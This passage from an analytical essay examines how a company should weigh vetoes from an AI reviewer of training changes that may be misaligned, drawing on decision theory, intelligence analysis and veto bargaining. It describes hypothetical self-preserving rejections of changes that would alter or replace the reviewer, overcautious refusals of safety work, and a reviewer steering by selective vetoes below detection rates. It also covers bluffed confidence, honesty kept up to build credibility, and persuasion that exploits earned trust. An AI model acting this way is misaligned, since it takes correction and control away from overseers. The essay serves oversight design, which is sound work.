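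At a 7% chance of harm, the company should defer only if allowing a harmful change would be more than about 13 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Some changes easily meet that condition. If the harm would be 100 times as bad, the company should defer whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%, so a single block is reason enough to drop a change that the engineers think is fine. Even then, the company should not defer if the reviewer has already rejected 15 of 100 carefully reviewed changes, because another block would leave the chance of harm at 0.8%, which is below the threshold.

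The head of training can override a block and still order an investigation of the reviewer. In the example, a 7% chance of harm is too low to stop the change, but a 17% chance that the reviewer is faulty may justify an investigation.

### When a hold is worth the delay

A hold is worth its cost only if the company might learn something that changes its decision. Investigating the change is worth at most the expected cost of the mistake it could prevent. After careful review, the company would override the rejection at an expected cost of about $139,000, so even a perfect test is worth no more than that. If each day of delay costs $25,000, waiting six days for a test would cost $150,000, which is more than any test could be worth.

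Most tests are imperfect. Suppose a longer trial run would catch 80% of harmful changes but also flag 10% of harmless ones. A clean result would lower the chance of harm from 7% to under 2%, and the company would go ahead. An alarm would raise it to about 37%, and the company would drop the change. Mistakes would still cost the company about $46,000 on average, so the test would save about $93,000 before counting the delay. The test is worth running if it takes three days, but not four.

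Even a quick test isn't worth waiting for if its result can't change the decision. Suppose nobody has reviewed the change, so the chance of harm after the block is 44%, and a short trial run would reveal only 20% of harmful changes without raising any false alarms. A clean result would lower the chance of harm to about 39%, still far above the 9% threshold, so the company would drop the change whatever the trial showed.

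The same method can estimate the value of investigating the reviewer. For one carefully reviewed change, the company would override the block whatever it learned about the reviewer. Even learning that the reviewer was sound would raise its estimate of the chance of harm after a block only from 7% to about 8%.

Knowing whether the reviewer is faulty is worth much more across many changes that people have not reviewed. If the company knew that the reviewer was faulty, it would ignore the blocks, because the chance of harm would be back at 5%, below the threshold. Each override would save an average of $90,000 compared with deferring. There is a 10% chance that the reviewer is faulty, and a faulty reviewer blocks about 100 changes in 1,000, so finding out before those decisions is worth about $900,000, compared with less than $10,000 for one blocked change. An overseer who considers each block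 separately could therefore reasonably decide each time not to investigate the reviewer, and lose a great deal overall.

### What makes a rejection a warning

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem, because one troop movement rarely shows whether a country is about to attack. During the Cold War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning, in which they listed the steps an adversary might take before an attack and then watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts this method to AI. It defines an indicator as a theoretical behaviour that could signal progress toward losing control of a system, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour. Its seven indicators include deception, self-preservation and scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals). Unexplained rejections are not on the list, but a run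 of them might count as an indication of self-preservation if the rejected changes would all have made the next model less like the reviewer.

How strongly a behaviour warns of a fault depends on how much more often faulty systems show it than sound ones do. Intelligence analysts call this the behaviour's diagnosticity, and matching the behaviour to a list does not establish it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA analyst Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), illustrates this with a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause it.

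If a rejection is equally likely under both hypotheses about the reviewer, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The first block in the worked example came close to this, with a ratio of 0.925. Ten such blocks may annoy engineers and make them doubt the reviewer, but they aren't evidence against it if a sound reviewer would have been just as likely to produce the same ten.

Some behaviours are much more diagnostic than a rejection because sound systems hardly ever show them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* analyses incidents in which frontier AI models broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorization. A reviewer that did this should alarm the company far more than one that blocked a change, since blocking changes is part of its job. Some other signs are harder to weigh. Tkeshelashvili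 and colleagues treat missing reasoning and fabricated rationales as indications of scheming, but a model with no hidden aim may also give reasons that did not produce its decision. Until someone measures how often models with and without hidden aims do this, nobody can say how strong the evidence is.

How much a block should change the company's mind depends on which change was blocked. The faulty reviewer in the worked example rejects changes at random, but a misaligned one would probably be selective. Suppose it behaves like a sound reviewer except that it rejects 80% of harmless changes that would make the next model less like itself. If the company's reviewer must be one of these two kinds, a single block of such a change, after careful human review, lowers the chance that the reviewer is sound from 90% to about 38%. A block of any other change would leave that chance at 90%, because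 both kinds of reviewer treat those changes the same way.

A misaligned reviewer might even be what Collins and colleagues call "anti-reliable", meaning its reports tend to be the opposite of the truth. If it mostly blocked changes that would correct its own faults, a block would be evidence that the change was worth making. But the company would need strong evidence of that pattern before acting on it, because if the reviewer were actually sound, the company would be favoring the changes most likely to do harm.

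A pattern can stop persuading people if they keep finding innocent explanations for it. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. By then, analysts who don't expect an invasion have usually concluded that the large country is applying extreme pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely under that explanation as under a planned invasion, so they hardly change the analysts' minds. The company could make the same mistake. After the reviewer blocks several changes to the next model's character, the engineers might decide that it is sound but especially cautious about character. Further blocks, however many, would then fit that explanation about as well as they fit misalignment.

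Heuer's chapter recommends looking for evidence that would rule an explanation out, since a long list of evidence can be consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. It also recommends asking what expected evidence is missing. If the engineers are right that the reviewer is simply cautious about character, it should also block risky changes that would make the next model more like itself. If it lets those through, their explanation becomes less likely.

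Overseers who wait for an unmistakable warning may wait too long. Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security. Suppose, in the reviewer example, that the company investigates only if the reviewer rejects at least 15 of 100 carefully reviewed changes. It would then be almost sure that the reviewer was faulty, but only about 7% of faulty reviewers would reach that number. A trigger of 10 would catch about 55% of faulty reviewers and flag between 4% and 5% of sound ones. A trigger of 8 would catch about 79% and flag about 18%. The company can choose among these triggers by weighing the effort of investigating a sound reviewer against the harm of keeping a faulty one. It should choose before the count begins, when nobody yet has a particular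 change they want approved.

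## How far to follow an adviser that may be misaligned

The company had to guess how a faulty reviewer behaves to work out what a block was worth. A reviewer that rejects changes at random calls for a different response from one that rejects them to protect itself, and nobody can list every way an AI system's aims might go wrong. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) shows how to decide without such a list.

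In their theory, an adviser is aligned with a known probability, α, and then truthfully reports its beliefs. Otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The decision-maker settles in advance how to respond to each possible report, and judges any such rule by this sum:

α × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (average payoff if its reports do the most damage)

The decision-maker can't rule out any report from a misaligned system, and so looks for a guarantee that holds whatever the system does. This means planning for the most damaging reports, which doesn't require believing that the AI is hostile.

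### Following every verdict or none

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 unreviewed training changes are harmful. Each harmless change is worth $200,000 to the company, and each harmful one costs it $2 million. A sound reviewer has the same error rates as before. The changes it accepts would earn a total of about $170 million, and those it rejects would lose about $80 million. A company that ignored its reviewer and adopted every change would earn the difference, $90 million.

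The most damaging reviewer knows everything a sound reviewer knows but reverses every verdict, so a company that followed it would lose $80 million. If the reviewer is 90% likely to be aligned, following it is worth about $145 million on average, well above the $90 million from ignoring it. If it is only 60% likely to be aligned, following it is worth $70 million, and the company should ignore it. The two options are equal when α, the probability that the reviewer is aligned, is about 68%.

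More generally, let G be the total gain from the items that a truthful adviser would accept, and L the total loss from those it would reject. The decision-maker should follow the adviser when:

α > max(L, G) / (L + G)

This threshold is at least one half. Dworczak and Smolin prove that when the decision-maker can only accept or reject and has no information of their own, the best policy is either to follow every verdict or to follow none. In special cases, a selective rule can do equally well.

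The required probability that the reviewer is aligned rises when the company's default choice is already good. Among changes that have passed careful human review, only 0.5% are harmful, so adopting all 1,000 earns $189 million. Even a reviewer that never made an honest mistake could save the company only $10 million, while a misaligned one could block improvements worth $199 million. The company should therefore let a reviewer that makes no honest mistakes decide only if it is more than 95% likely to be aligned.

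### Clipping extreme reports

Partial trust becomes possible when the overseer has other evidence or more than two options. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule is then to choose a *trust region*, a set of beliefs that the overseer accepts as reported. If a report falls outside the region, the overseer acts on the belief inside it that would lead to the best action if the report were true. For a yes-or-no question, the region is a range of probabilities around the overseer's starting estimate, and the overseer replaces any report outside the range with the nearer end.

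Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to send a patient for more tests. An AI system reads the patient's x-ray and reports a probability of illness, while the doctor forms a separate estimate from an interview. Before either looks, the chance of illness is 50%. The two sources are equally informative, and a wrong decision costs the same in either direction. The lower end of the trust region is then:

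(√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)) / 2α

The upper end is the same distance from 100%.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI is 90% likely to be aligned. It puts the patient's chance of illness at 1% and so recommends against further tests, while the doctor estimates 80% from the interview alone. If the doctor took the AI's estimate at face value, the combined estimate would be 4%, and the patient would go home. If the doctor clips the AI's estimate to 24%, the combined estimate is 56%, and the doctor orders the tests. Clipping lets a near-certain rejection count as evidence but prevents it from outweighing strong evidence of illness.

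Extreme reports deserve this treatment because a truthful adviser seldom holds such extreme beliefs, while a misaligned adviser does the most damage by pushing the decision-maker as far as possible in the wrong direction. A misaligned adviser therefore has no reason to send a moderate report.

The range of reports to accept at face value also depends on which error is worse. If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the doctor should accept higher reports at face value and be more skeptical of low ones. Similarly, a head of training who has other evidence and fears harmful changes more than lost improvements should discount the reviewer's reassurances more than its alarms. Clipping is another reason to ask the reviewer for forecasts as well as verdicts, since a block alone doesn't show whether the reviewer's risk estimate is 15% or 99%.

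### When the adviser is probably misaligned

On a yes-or-no question, advice has no guaranteed value unless the adviser is more than 50% likely to be aligned. At or below that level, a misaligned adviser can lie just often enough to cancel the truthful reports. Cancelling them is harder when there are more possible answers. Dworczak and Smolin show that with N possible answers, the threshold can fall as low as 1/N.

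Suppose the engineers know that a training change contains a fault in one of ten equally likely components, and they have time to inspect only one. A random choice has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If they inspect the component the reviewer names, their chance is at least α, the probability that the reviewer is aligned, even if a misaligned reviewer always names the wrong component. The advice is therefore worth taking if the reviewer is more than 10% likely to be aligned. A company could sensibly ignore a reviewer's verdicts and still use its hints about where to look, if people can check what they find there.

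### Limiting how many items the system may reject

In the worst case for the 1,000 unreviewed changes, the reviewer would invert every verdict and block more than 900 changes, and the company would notice long before the end. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) builds a theory around this kind of check. An overseer often can't verify individual decisions but can easily count them, and so can fix in advance how many items the system accepts.

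Fudenberg and Liang write about doctors treating patients, but their theory fits a lender just as well. Accepting an applicant who will repay is worth 1, accepting one who won't is worth -1, and rejecting anyone is worth 0. The lender knows from past records what share of each group of applicants will repay. It does not know how any further information about them relates to repayment, or whether the AI system acts to help or harm it. The fixed treatment rate in the theory becomes a fixed number of acceptances, and therefore of rejections, in each group.

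Take a group of 100 applicants, of whom 60 will repay.

| Arrangement | Payoff if the AI is aligned | Payoff if the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 20 | 20 |
| AI rejects as many as it likes | 60 | −40 |
| AI must reject 40 | 60 | −20 |
| AI must reject 20 | 40 | 0 |
| AI must reject 20, and nothing it sees can put anyone's chance of repaying above 75% | 40 | 10 |

At the *distrust point*, the lender accepts everyone, so the AI has no influence and its aims don't affect the payoff. At the *reliance point*, the lender requires the AI to reject 40 applicants, the number who won't repay. An aligned AI rejects exactly those people. A misaligned one rejects 40 who would have repaid and accepts the other 20 along with all 40 who won't. Compared with accepting everyone, the lender gains 40 if the AI is aligned and loses 40 if it is misaligned.

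Halving the number of rejections halves both the possible gain and the possible loss, so a limit on rejections caps the damage but does not improve the ratio of gain to loss. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's inputs are unrestricted, the best available combinations of best and worst case lie on a straight line between the distrust point and the reliance point, and each added unit of possible gain brings one more unit of possible loss. If the lender judges each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, it should ignore the AI when the worst case gets more than half the weight and choose the reliance point when it gets less.

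The cap still matters, because checking a system's claims against known totals is a weak safeguard. In an earlier version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the AI describes which people would benefit, and the overseer acts on the description. In lending terms, suppose that of 100 applicants, the 40 who share some trait will repay and the other 60 will not. The AI reports that none of the 40 will repay and that two thirds of the 60 will. This matches the lender's records, because the total is still 40. The lender accepts all 60, and nobody repays. If the lender had fixed the number of acceptances at 40, a misaligned AI could still have chosen only people who would not repay, but there would have been 40 bad loans instead of 60.

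A fixed denial rate would likewise have kept denials from doubling after nH Predict was introduced, but the wrong patients could still have been denied. A fixed rate suits the AI reviewer less well. A lender with thousands of applicants can predict roughly how many won't repay, but harmful training changes are rare and may arrive in clusters. A quota would force the reviewer to let some harmful changes through when there were many, and to reject harmless ones when there were few. The company could instead investigate when the number of blocks is unusual.

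### Limiting what the system sees

The last row of the table has the same number of rejections and the same best case as the row above, but a better worst case because the AI's inputs are restricted. If nothing in an applicant's file can show that they are more than 75% likely to repay, a misaligned AI can't pick out 20 people who are certain to repay. On average, at least five of any 20 it rejects would not have repaid. An aligned AI can still find 20 who won't repay, because the restriction doesn't remove the information that identifies them. The lender now stands to gain 20 or lose 10.

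Fudenberg and Liang show that the best restriction is one-sided in this way. If most items are good, the overseer should let the system see information that identifies bad items and limit information that identifies the best ones. If most items are bad, the overseer should limit information that identifies the very worst, because the main danger is that a misaligned system will accept them. For the group in the table, a 75% ceiling is ideal for a lender that gives the worst case about 53% of the weight. If the inputs were unrestricted, the same lender should ignore the AI.

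These restrictions are hard to put into practice. The lender has to know how much a piece of information could reveal about repayment, at most, without knowing how the two are related. A bank statement that exposes a bad borrower can equally well identify an excellent one. The company might give the AI reviewer test results and crash logs but leave out notes on how a change would affect the next model's character. A reviewer that couldn't tell which changes threatened its own traits couldn't single them out. But a capable reviewer might infer the purpose of a change from its code, and the missing notes might have helped an aligned reviewer find a real fault.

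### Starting with the closest calls

Fudenberg and Liang recommend that an overseer with several groups of items start by letting the system choose in the groups whose share of good items is closest to one half. If d is the distance between a group's share and one half, the overseer should rely on the system only when the worst case gets a weight below 1 / (1 + 2d). The limit is 83% for a group in which 60% will repay a loan and 56% for one in which 90% will. A lender that gives the worst case 70% of the weight should therefore use the system for the 60% group and accept everyone in the 90% group.

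The reason is that input restrictions protect the lender less when the odds are lopsided. No restriction can push the ceiling below the group's average repayment rate. In the 90% group, a misaligned AI can therefore always reject people of whom 90% would have repaid, even if it picks them at random. In the 60% group, the lender can set the ceiling much lower.

Even odds matter here only because accepting a good proposal gains as much as accepting a bad one loses. When the stakes are unequal, the overseer should start by relying on the adviser for proposals near the point where accepting and rejecting are equally attractive. For the company's training changes, that point is a 9% chance of harm. Unreviewed changes, at 5%, are closer to it than carefully reviewed ones, at 0.5%, so the company should rely on its reviewer for unreviewed changes first. *Robust Trust* reaches the same order with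 a different argument.

### What the two theories take for granted

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin's overseer must know how likely the adviser is to be aligned and how well informed it is, but makes the final decision and can weigh other evidence. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang's overseer lets the system decide on individual items, and needs reliable base rates and bounds on the inputs. This overseer doesn't need a probability of alignment, only a weight for the worst case, which also covers the possibility that the unknown facts turn out as badly as they could. *Robust Trust* suits a head of training judging one block better, while *Friend or Foe* better suits an institution screening thousands of people.

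Both theories describe a single round of decisions, so neither includes a way to learn whether the system is aligned. In *Robust Trust*, the 15 rejections in 100 that made the company stop trusting its reviewer would not change α. The overseer would have to use the record to revise α separately before applying the rule again.

Both also assume that the system is either fully aligned or as harmful as possible. Fudenberg and Liang name partial alignment as an open question. Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that trusting a system with whatever problem comes up requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating in a particular context can make sense even with significant misalignment, because the system may be more accurate or open up better options. An older theory shows how much an overseer can learn from a system whose aims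 differ only somewhat from the overseer's.

### Advice from a mildly biased adviser

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a theory of *cheap talk*, messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and that the listener can't verify. They found that a modest conflict of interest makes advice vaguer but still useful.

Suppose the true risk of a training change is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The company wants to act on the true figure, but the reviewer wants it to act as if the risk were 12 points higher. If the company believed exact numbers, the reviewer would exaggerate, so the company can't trust them. It can trust the reviewer to say whether the risk is below or above 26%. The company then acts on the average for the reported range, which is 13% for "below 26%" and 63% for "above 26%". When the true risk is 20%, the reviewer would like the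 company to act on 32%, which is closer to 13% than to 63%, so it truthfully reports "below 26%". When the true risk is exactly 26%, the reviewer would like the company to act on 38%, which is halfway between 13% and 63%, so it has no preference between the two messages.

If b is the size of the bias, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, and N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of one point (b = 0.01) allows at most seven ranges, four points allow four, and 12 points allow two. At 25 points or more, the messages carry no information. A plain verdict of "accept" or "reject" resembles the two-range case. A rejection from a mildly overcautious reviewer is therefore evidence of risk, but it covers many levels of risk, including some the company would have accepted.

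In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a number between 0 and 1, a stated bias and a payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), they averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the bias, compared with predictions of 0.18 to 0.53. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

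This is only weak evidence of honesty, because the models would not have gained by being vague. The experiment's listener was a statistical procedure that had already learned to correct for each model's exaggeration. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the models usually did worse under their own payoff rule. Some could have played strategically, however. Given the hint, four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did.

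The company also has a harder task than the experiment's listener, because it doesn't know its reviewer's bias and can estimate it only from forecasts it can check against outcomes. Some distortions do harm even when the listener understands them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) analyse an AI whose objective rewards both accuracy and telling people what they would like to believe. Sophisticated users can correct for the predictable slant, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts.

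### When the adviser has a reputation to protect

An overseer who consults the same adviser repeatedly can learn from its record, which gives the adviser a reason to manage that record. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and sees an outcome only if she delegates.

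Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed every strategic agent was honest, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, so an agent could bluff without damaging its reputation for honesty. They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They estimate that this kind of reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation, and that most of that loss comes from missing information that no user, however sophisticated, could recover.

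The contrast with the cheap-talk experiment suggests that the form of a report matters. A listener can correct a number that is always 12 points too high. But if the only possible reports are "high" and "low", a false "high" looks exactly like a true one, just as an unjustified block looks exactly like a justified one.

In this game, an agent that expects to fail may also report low confidence so that the user turns it down and never sees the failure. A language model that refused tasks it expected to do badly would protect its record in the same way. An AI reviewer that cared about its reputation would have a similar reason to block too much. Its bad approvals can ruin a training run, but the company learns that a block was wrong only if it overrides the block.

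A misaligned adviser may also be honest for a while to build credibility. Arghal and colleagues cite 1985 work by Sobel showing that a sender may communicate more honestly over repeated dealings for this reason. A reviewer could judge routine changes honestly and then use the credibility it gained to stop a change that mattered to it. If a misaligned reviewer would have earned the same good record, that record would be no evidence of alignment.

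The overseer can reward honesty or make tests hard to recognise. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats a system's future freedom as an incentive in itself, since its current reports and outcomes can change how tightly people control it later. Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 version describes a proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen to test an AI without revealing which tasks are real. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks well enough to tell tests from real tasks, and the overseer can run enough tests, a misaligned system will either reveal itself eventually or behave well throughout to avoid detection.

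Tests of this kind are easier to interpret when the system passes. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume that an AI can hide a capability but can't fake one. If the company plants a subtle fault in a training change and the reviewer finds it, the reviewer has shown it can find such faults. If the reviewer lets the change through, it may have missed the fault or chosen not to report it.

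## Whether rejecting is the safe side to err on

An overseer who can't tell whether an AI reviewer was right to block a change may still defer to it, because a wrong approval can do lasting harm, while a wrong rejection usually leaves things as they were. A bad training change could give the next model a trait that nobody notices until millions of people are using it. If the reviewer blocks a harmless change, the company keeps its current process and can still make the change next month.

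This is the best argument for deferring to rejections in particular, and it can change a decision. The earlier cost of $200,000 for blocking a harmless change assumes that the company never reverses the block. If reversing it within a month cuts the loss to $20,000, and the company discovers half of its wrong blocks, a wrong block costs $110,000 on average. The company should then defer whenever the chance of harm is above about 5%, instead of 9%, so it should follow a block on a carefully reviewed change, where the chance is 7%. But if it discovers fewer than about 28% of its wrong blocks, overriding the block on that change is cheaper again.

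Research on cautious agents also supports treating rejection as the safer error. In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh studied learning programs that must either predict accurately or admit that they don't know, which they may do only a limited number of times. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter described an agent that judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any of its plausible models of the world, and can hand control to a human mentor. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

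*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its GPT models should behave. An agent pays a user's bills automatically, but checks with the user first when a payee's bank details have changed. Asking takes a moment, while money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

All these systems pass the decision to someone else when they stop. The mentor acts, or the user confirms the payment. If the company treats a block as final, the decision doesn't pass to anyone else. The research therefore supports building systems that stop and ask more strongly than it supports treating their rejections as final.

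### When leaving things alone does harm

Suppose a model already in use has a flaw that costs its users $50,000 a day, and the reviewer blocks the fix. If the company can't repair the flaw any other way for 40 days, wrongly blocking the fix costs $2 million, as much as letting a harmful change through. The company should then defer only if the chance that the fix is harmful is above 50%. Even if nobody else has reviewed the fix, a block raises that chance only to 44%, so the company should override it. This case is plausible because language models sometimes refuse to help with safety research.

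Drug regulators can err by approving an ineffective drug or by rejecting an effective one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harms of these two errors. The usual standard for a trial allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. They calculated that the best figure was between 24% and 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By their calculation, the usual standard was far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, so there is no general rule that rejecting is the safer mistake.

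In an emergency, there may be no time to find out whether a rejection was right. A machine can fail safely only if it has a safe state to fail into. A train can brake to a halt, but an airliner in flight can't just stop. If an AI system running a power grid refuses to disconnect one district during a fault, the whole region may go dark before anyone can investigate the refusal. Overseers of such a system need to decide in advance who can act without it.

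The argument for rejecting reverses when the reviewer blocks its own correction or replacement. If the company wrongly approves a new version, it can restore the old one from a saved copy, provided it notices the problem. If it wrongly follows the block, a possibly misaligned reviewer stays in place and can block the next attempt to correct it, so this mistake may be hard to undo. A block of this kind should also increase suspicion of the reviewer more than any other.

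Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The system must shut down when asked, must not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and must not try to get the button pressed. The last condition implies that stopping isn't automatically safe either, since a system that arranges its own shutdown also takes the decision away from people. Potham (2025) proposes making corrigibility a system's basic motive, so that it values people's ability to guide and correct it above everything else. A reviewer with that motive might warn that its replacement was worse, but it would have no reason to block the replacement. The company can get part of this protection without instilling that motive if it asks the reviewer to comment on changes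 to itself or its successors but gives it no veto over them.

### Steering by elimination

A reviewer that can only say no can still pursue aims of its own, because blocking some options changes which ones the company ends up with. If the engineers have eight equally good ways to mix the training data and the reviewer blocks seven of them, the reviewer has chosen the mix.

The amount of choice can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. If a fraction *a* of the options survives, selection can supply at most:

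log₂(1/a) bits

If one proposal in eight survives, the formula gives 3 bits. This is a maximum, because a reviewer that blocked seven of the eight mixes at random wouldn't steer the company toward anything. The steering depends on how closely the blocks track some property of the options. If a share q of all proposals has the property, its share among the survivors can't exceed q/a, where a is the fraction of proposals that survive. Blocking seven in eight can therefore make a property up to eight times as common, for example raising it from 5% of proposals to 40% of survivors.

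A reviewer can shape a design through many small rejections. Suppose the company makes twenty design decisions, each between two options that the engineers consider equally good. A reviewer that determines which option is chosen each time supplies 20 bits of information, which is enough to select one of 1,048,576 possible designs. It would need to block only about ten proposals, because on average the engineers would propose its preferred option first in half of the decisions.

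Ten blocks in twenty decisions would attract attention. A reviewer that rejected carefully reviewed changes only as often as a sound reviewer does, about 5.4% of the time, could supply at most 0.08 bits per decision and would need about 250 decisions to supply 20 bits. So a limit on the rejection rate, like the one in Fudenberg and Liang's theory, slows steering but doesn't prevent it. An overseer who only counts blocks also won't see which kinds of changes the reviewer favors. To see that, the overseer has to compare the accepted changes with everything the engineers proposed and look for a property that is more common among the accepted ones.

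A reviewer that can only veto must choose among the things others propose. If none of the proposals would weaken the company's monitoring, rejecting some of them can't produce one that does. This protection is weaker if AI systems write many of the proposals, because a misaligned reviewer may find what it wants among them, especially if copies of the same model write and review them. The reviewer can also nearly always keep things as they are by rejecting changes, which may be all it needs if it wants future models to stay like itself.

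### Veto players and the people who make proposals

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding a veto player never makes more changes possible, and it usually makes fewer possible. Some constitutions add second chambers or supermajority rules to protect arrangements that would be hard to restore. A company that gives an AI reviewer a veto likewise makes its present arrangements, including any faults, harder to change.

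How much a veto player gains also depends on who makes the proposals. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that someone who controls what goes to a vote can get much of what they want, because the voters can only compare the proposal with the status quo. Suppose the engineers want to raise the next model's bluntness from 0 to 10 on some scale, while the reviewer prefers 3. If the reviewer accepts any level at least as close to 3 as 0 is, it will accept anything up to 6. Engineers who know this will propose 6, which suits the reviewer no better than leaving the level at 0. A veto player whose preferences are known to the proposer may therefore gain only protection from outcomes worse than the status quo.

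A reviewer can get more of what it wants if the engineers don't know what it will accept. It can block 6, then 5, then 4, until they offer 3. Charles Cameron, in *Veto Bargaining* (2000), found that American presidents similarly veto bills they would find acceptable in order to get a better offer from Congress. The company can't tell whether the reviewer rejected 6 because it is dangerous or because it is holding out for 3. Engineers who respond to each unexplained block by revising the change until it passes are bargaining with the reviewer, even if they don't realize it.

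This also weakens the protection that comes from letting only people propose changes. Engineers learn which changes the reviewer blocks and may stop suggesting them to save time. The number of blocks would then fall while the reviewer's influence grew. To notice this, the company would need a record of the changes its engineers considered but did not submit.

### Trust built on sound warnings

Even an AI adviser without a formal veto can gain something close to one by being right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical in which a busy politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spends hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician learns to listen whenever it pushes back. Later it falsely claims that a longtime adviser is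 secretly undermining the politician. Staff and a think tank seem to confirm the story, but their information also comes from the AI. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the many surprising ones that turned out to be true.

The story is hypothetical, and it assumes an AI that is trying to deceive and a government that has taken no precautions. Real overseers would also be tempted to draw its lesson about listening, because their experience of rejections is one-sided. If they override a correct warning, they remember the damage and learn to defer. If they override a mistaken warning, nothing happens, and they have little reason to remember it. If they follow a mistaken warning, they usually never find out that it was mistaken. Overseers can therefore become steadily more deferential even if the warnings become no more accurate. Recording every overridden rejection,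 including those where no harm followed, would correct part of this bias.

The warnings that build this habit of deferring can all be sound, and people benefit from following them. The habit becomes dangerous when people also defer on subjects where the reviewer has something to gain, such as its own retraining.

The post suggests that governments avoid giving copies of one AI a large shared memory through which to coordinate, and that they place AIs with conflicting goals where they can expose each other's lies. It also suggests that outside researchers test models for honesty and publicize the failures. The post doesn't expect any of these precautions to solve the problem. People who distrust very capable AIs will work more slowly than people who trust them, and may lose out to them. The pressure to trust an AI is strongest when it has been right most of the time.

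### Refusing to take part and stopping others

The argument that a rejection leaves things as they were applies better to a refusal than to a veto. As long as people can do the work without the model, a refusal limits only what the model does, and the result is still up to them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on this distinction. Its few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, restrict Claude's own actions and do not direct it to prevent other people from doing these things, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by declining. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that refusals can be unsafe if Claude uses them as leverage for wider influence. They want Claude's objections to be aimed at not taking part rather than at steering the outcome. A model that refused to work on any part of a project until the company changed its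 training plans would fail this test, even though it had only declined to work.

Under the constitution, Claude may refuse to actively participate in projects it finds morally abhorrent, and it may oppose a correction through legitimate channels, but not by lying or sabotage. It may also decline without giving its reasons, but it should be open about its reasoning and motives with the people responsible for it, so the head of training could reasonably expect more of an explanation than a stranger could.

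OpenAI added a section on human oversight to its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article, the section belongs to the highest level of rules, which no instruction in a conversation can override. GPT must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct or replace it or shut it down, and must pause or stop work when they tell it to. It may not hide or misrepresent relevant information, obstruct corrections or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. These duties also cover people's control of future models. If GPT disagrees with an authorized decision, it should raise its concerns through proper channels where they exist. The previous version, from August, already told the model not to aim at avoiding shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

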